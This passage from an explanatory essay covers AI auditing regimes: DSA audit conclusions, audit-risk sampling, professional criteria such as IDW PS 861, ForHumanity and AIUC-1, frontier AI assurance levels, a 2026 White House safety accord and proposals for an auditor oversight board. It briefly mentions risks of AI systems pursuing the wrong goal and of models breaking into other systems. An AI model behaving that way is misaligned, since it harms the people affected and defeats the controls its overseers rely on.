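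Under the DSA, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Lam and colleagues found that the DSA was the only regulation they reviewed that specifies audit outcomes. "Positive with comments" can mean that the platform complies but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks, so a reader who sees only "positive" could miss an important reservation.

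The overall opinion is even less informative, because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails fifteen, so readers have to compare the separate conclusions.

The auditor selects the methods by analysing three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform breaches a duty in the first place, control risk is the chance that its own controls don't catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor doesn't either. Accountants often express the relationship as

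audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose two auditors examine how a platform handles complaints. Both want an audit risk of at most 5% and put the inherent risk at 50%. The first trusts the platform's controls and puts the control risk at 40%, which allows a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 25%. The second puts the control risk at 80%, which allows a detection risk of only 12.5%. If a breach affects 5% of complaints, the first auditor needs a random sample of 28 for the required chance of finding at least one affected complaint, and the second needs 41. Both followed the rules, but the first is more likely to miss the breach.

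The auditors also come from different professions. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024, but Holistic AI, which Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded, audited Wikipedia. The differences between auditors' verdicts are hard to measure because each platform hires one auditor for a given year, so a harsher report could result from a stricter auditor, a worse platform or a more demanding benchmark. The Commission could measure how much the verdicts differ by paying a second firm to audit a few platforms again under the same benchmarks.

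### Criteria written by auditors and insurers

Professional bodies have written criteria that companies can adopt without waiting for a law. In 2023, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), the association of German public auditors, published IDW PS 861, one of the first national standards of this kind. It covers voluntary audits of AI systems and builds on ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard.

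Under IDW PS 861, the company describes its AI system and states that it meets the criteria. The auditor then examines that statement. The criteria fall under four headings: ethical and legal requirements, traceability (which includes explainability), IT security and performance. The auditor can assess only whether the company's measures are suitable on a given date, or also whether they worked over a longer period. The longer audit would be more useful for the hiring tool, because the auditor could find that the company stopped calculating impact ratios in March.

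The headings are close to those of the academic frameworks, and the company still has to make them specific. If the company states in its description that the tool selects 80% of qualified applicants, the auditor can test that claim. The auditor should reject a description so vague that any result would satisfy it, because ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria. Between these cases, a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

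ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation founded by Ryan Carrier, tries to leave the auditor less room for judgement. Its volunteers write long lists of criteria based on laws such as the GDPR, and an auditor must find that a company either complies with each criterion or does not. This suits questions such as whether a company has appointed an ethics committee, but it is harder to apply to the quality of the committee's decisions. A list of yes-or-no questions may therefore favour things that are easy to document, which is the risk Raji and colleagues saw in checklists.

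The third example combines an old standard, SOC 2, with a new one, AIUC-1. A SOC 2 report assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Many companies ask for one before they buy cloud software. AIUC-1 covers AI agents and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures such agents. In 2026 the two organizations announced a joint offering of a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the technical testing of agents that this adds to an accountant's work, including new tests every quarter.

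Quarterly testing is clearly better than a certificate that lasts three years, but a fast-changing agent may still go through many versions between tests.

| Criteria | Written by | What the auditor decides | Who can earn money from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDW PS 861 | Association of German auditors | Whether the company's statement about its AI system is correct | German audit firms |
| ForHumanity | Volunteers at a non-profit | Whether the company complies with each criterion | Firms that sell audits, and ForHumanity through licences and training |
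| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Association of US accountants; an insurance start-up | Whether controls work, and whether the agent passes technical tests | Accounting and testing firms, and AIUC |
| Criterion audit | Lam and colleagues | Whether the system meets each condition derived from a law | BABL AI and other auditors |

The groups overlap: Shea Brown of BABL AI co-authored both the criterion audit and ForHumanity's guide to Local Law 144. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Anyone who earns money from audits has a reason to prefer criteria that companies can pass at a price they will pay. These ties are normal in a small field, though, and people without audit experience would probably write worse criteria.

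An insurer such as AIUC has a different incentive, because it may have to pay for the damage if it certifies and insures an unsafe agent. This gives it a reason to be strict, but only about losses its policies cover. A hiring agent that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants costs the insurer nothing unless some of them sue, and few applicants ever learn why they were rejected.

### Auditing the companies behind the most capable models

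None of these criteria were written mainly for the companies that train the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers these companies as whole organisations. It includes four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the system, such as pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or user data, and tampering with them
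- harms that emerge from widespread use, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

The criteria for each risk would come from the company's own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
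|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

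These levels measure the quality of the evidence, not the company's safety. Suppose a developer says that fewer than ten employees can copy its most capable model. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the access policy and interview the head of security. At a higher level, the auditor might inspect the permission records and try to copy the model using an ordinary employee's account. If the attempt succeeds, the company has failed a thorough audit, and readers can be more confident in that failure than in a competitor's pass at AAL-1.

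A reader could easily mistake "AAL-2" for a safety rating, as some people do with management system certificates, so reports would need to state the level and the verdict separately. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, which would help with models that change every few weeks.

The assurance levels don't supply the missing criteria. Brundage and colleagues call standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". Two of their three sources of criteria, company safety policies and "best practices", depend on the industry itself. A company could follow its own safety policy perfectly even if the policy is weak. Best practices may help if one developer is far ahead of the others, but if all developers neglect a risk, neglecting it becomes normal practice. Regulations could set a minimum, but few contain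 precise requirements for these models.

The authors work for universities and research groups, and for organisations that assess AI or sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Not all of them endorse every claim in the paper. The paper recommends that governments require frontier AI companies that sell to public bodies to have explicit insurance for AI risks, which would bring an AI insurer more customers. Its warning about companies that check their own work has a basis apart from this commercial interest, because developers now choose many of their own tests.

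### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it describes:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
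2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers.

The structure resembles that of a large bank, where an internal audit department and an outside auditor both report to the board. It lets auditors report problems to someone other than the managers responsible for them. This is better than having evaluators report only to the team that built the model.

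The accord creates no legal requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Under the accord, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, since an auditor might accept a narrow scope or might have helped design the controls under review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules and adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would gain from stricter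 qualifications for auditors, but their criticism is sound because "independent" has meant quite different things in the audits described so far.

In early December the White House announced dates for these commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To have an internal team that monitors the safety of its models, to have hired an outside auditor, and to have published a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls |
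| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for these controls, and to try to have an independent committee of its board meet and review compliance |

So each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to check that the criteria are suitable before it accepts the work. An auditor that signs a full contract in December could do this only if the company shows it a near-final draft of the standards.

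The companies could get around the problem by appointing a firm in December and agreeing the terms of the audit in February, or by asking it to begin with the safety policies they have already published. An auditor appointed early can also warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But if the auditor goes further and writes the standard, it would be poorly placed to report in the summer that the standard was too weak.

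Who writes the standards probably matters more than the order of the dates. The commitment is to "internal" standards, so there may be six different sets. As with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, a company with lax rules could get as good a report as one with strict rules. Readers could compare the reports only if the companies published their standards or agreed on common ones at their meetings.

As Stan notes, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table even if no one outside it had tested any of its controls.

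### Proposals for an audit standards board

With so many groups writing criteria, some researchers want a permanent body to do it. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing more standards can do harm because the standards become inconsistent and people ignore them. They propose a board that would develop audit methods and update them as the technology changes.

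Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects that work and can bar firms from practising. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the PCAOB's standards. Like the PCAOB, the AI body would be a non-profit with government approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

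Such a body could deal directly with opinion shopping. Lenient auditors now risk little more than their reputations, and clients may even prefer them. They would risk more if inspectors could reopen their files and put them out of business.

The PCAOB sets rules for auditors, while separate boards write the accounting rules that companies follow. Lam and colleagues confuse the two roles when they credit the international accounting standards to the IAASB, which writes auditing standards, instead of the International Accounting Standards Board. For AI, a body like the PCAOB could require every auditor of a hiring tool to use recent data, test a large enough sample and report conflicts of interest. It could not tell them whether to judge fairness by the impact ratio or by equalised odds unless it also had the authority to set the criteria that the tools must meet.

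That second job raises more serious objections, because technical experts have no special authority to choose between measures of fairness. A legislature could choose the measure, as New York City did when it wrote the impact ratio into law, and leave the methods to the board. But legislatures are slow to change their decisions, and they can also choose a poor measure, as the city did with its scoring rate.

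Companies could also capture the board. It would need people who understand the largest models, and most of those people work for the developers, have worked for them, or hope to. Lam and colleagues mention warranted concerns that companies will shape standards to suit themselves. Rules that keep board members from moving straight to or from the industry would help, but they would also exclude some of the best-informed candidates.

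Accountancy also suggests that there are limits to what a board can achieve. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 they found this in 39%. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. These rates are still high after two decades of inspections, though without the inspections nobody outside the firms would know about them. The accounting scholar Michael Power described a "regress of mistrust", in which people who distrust companies appoint auditors, come to distrust the auditors too, and appoint somebody to check them.

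A board may also raise costs. Desai, who favours stronger standards, warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. The hiring company might pay more for an accredited audit than it earned from the tool in its first year. Risk-based requirements would ease this problem, but a small company's tool can reject as many people as a large company's.

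A board that approves auditors can do little unless the law requires companies to use them. Without such a law, the board could remove a careless firm from its list, but developers could still hire that firm to sign their audit reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about a proposed framework for federal AI law. The framework reads as a list of obligations, including third-party audits, but some of them can't work until other things are in place. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.
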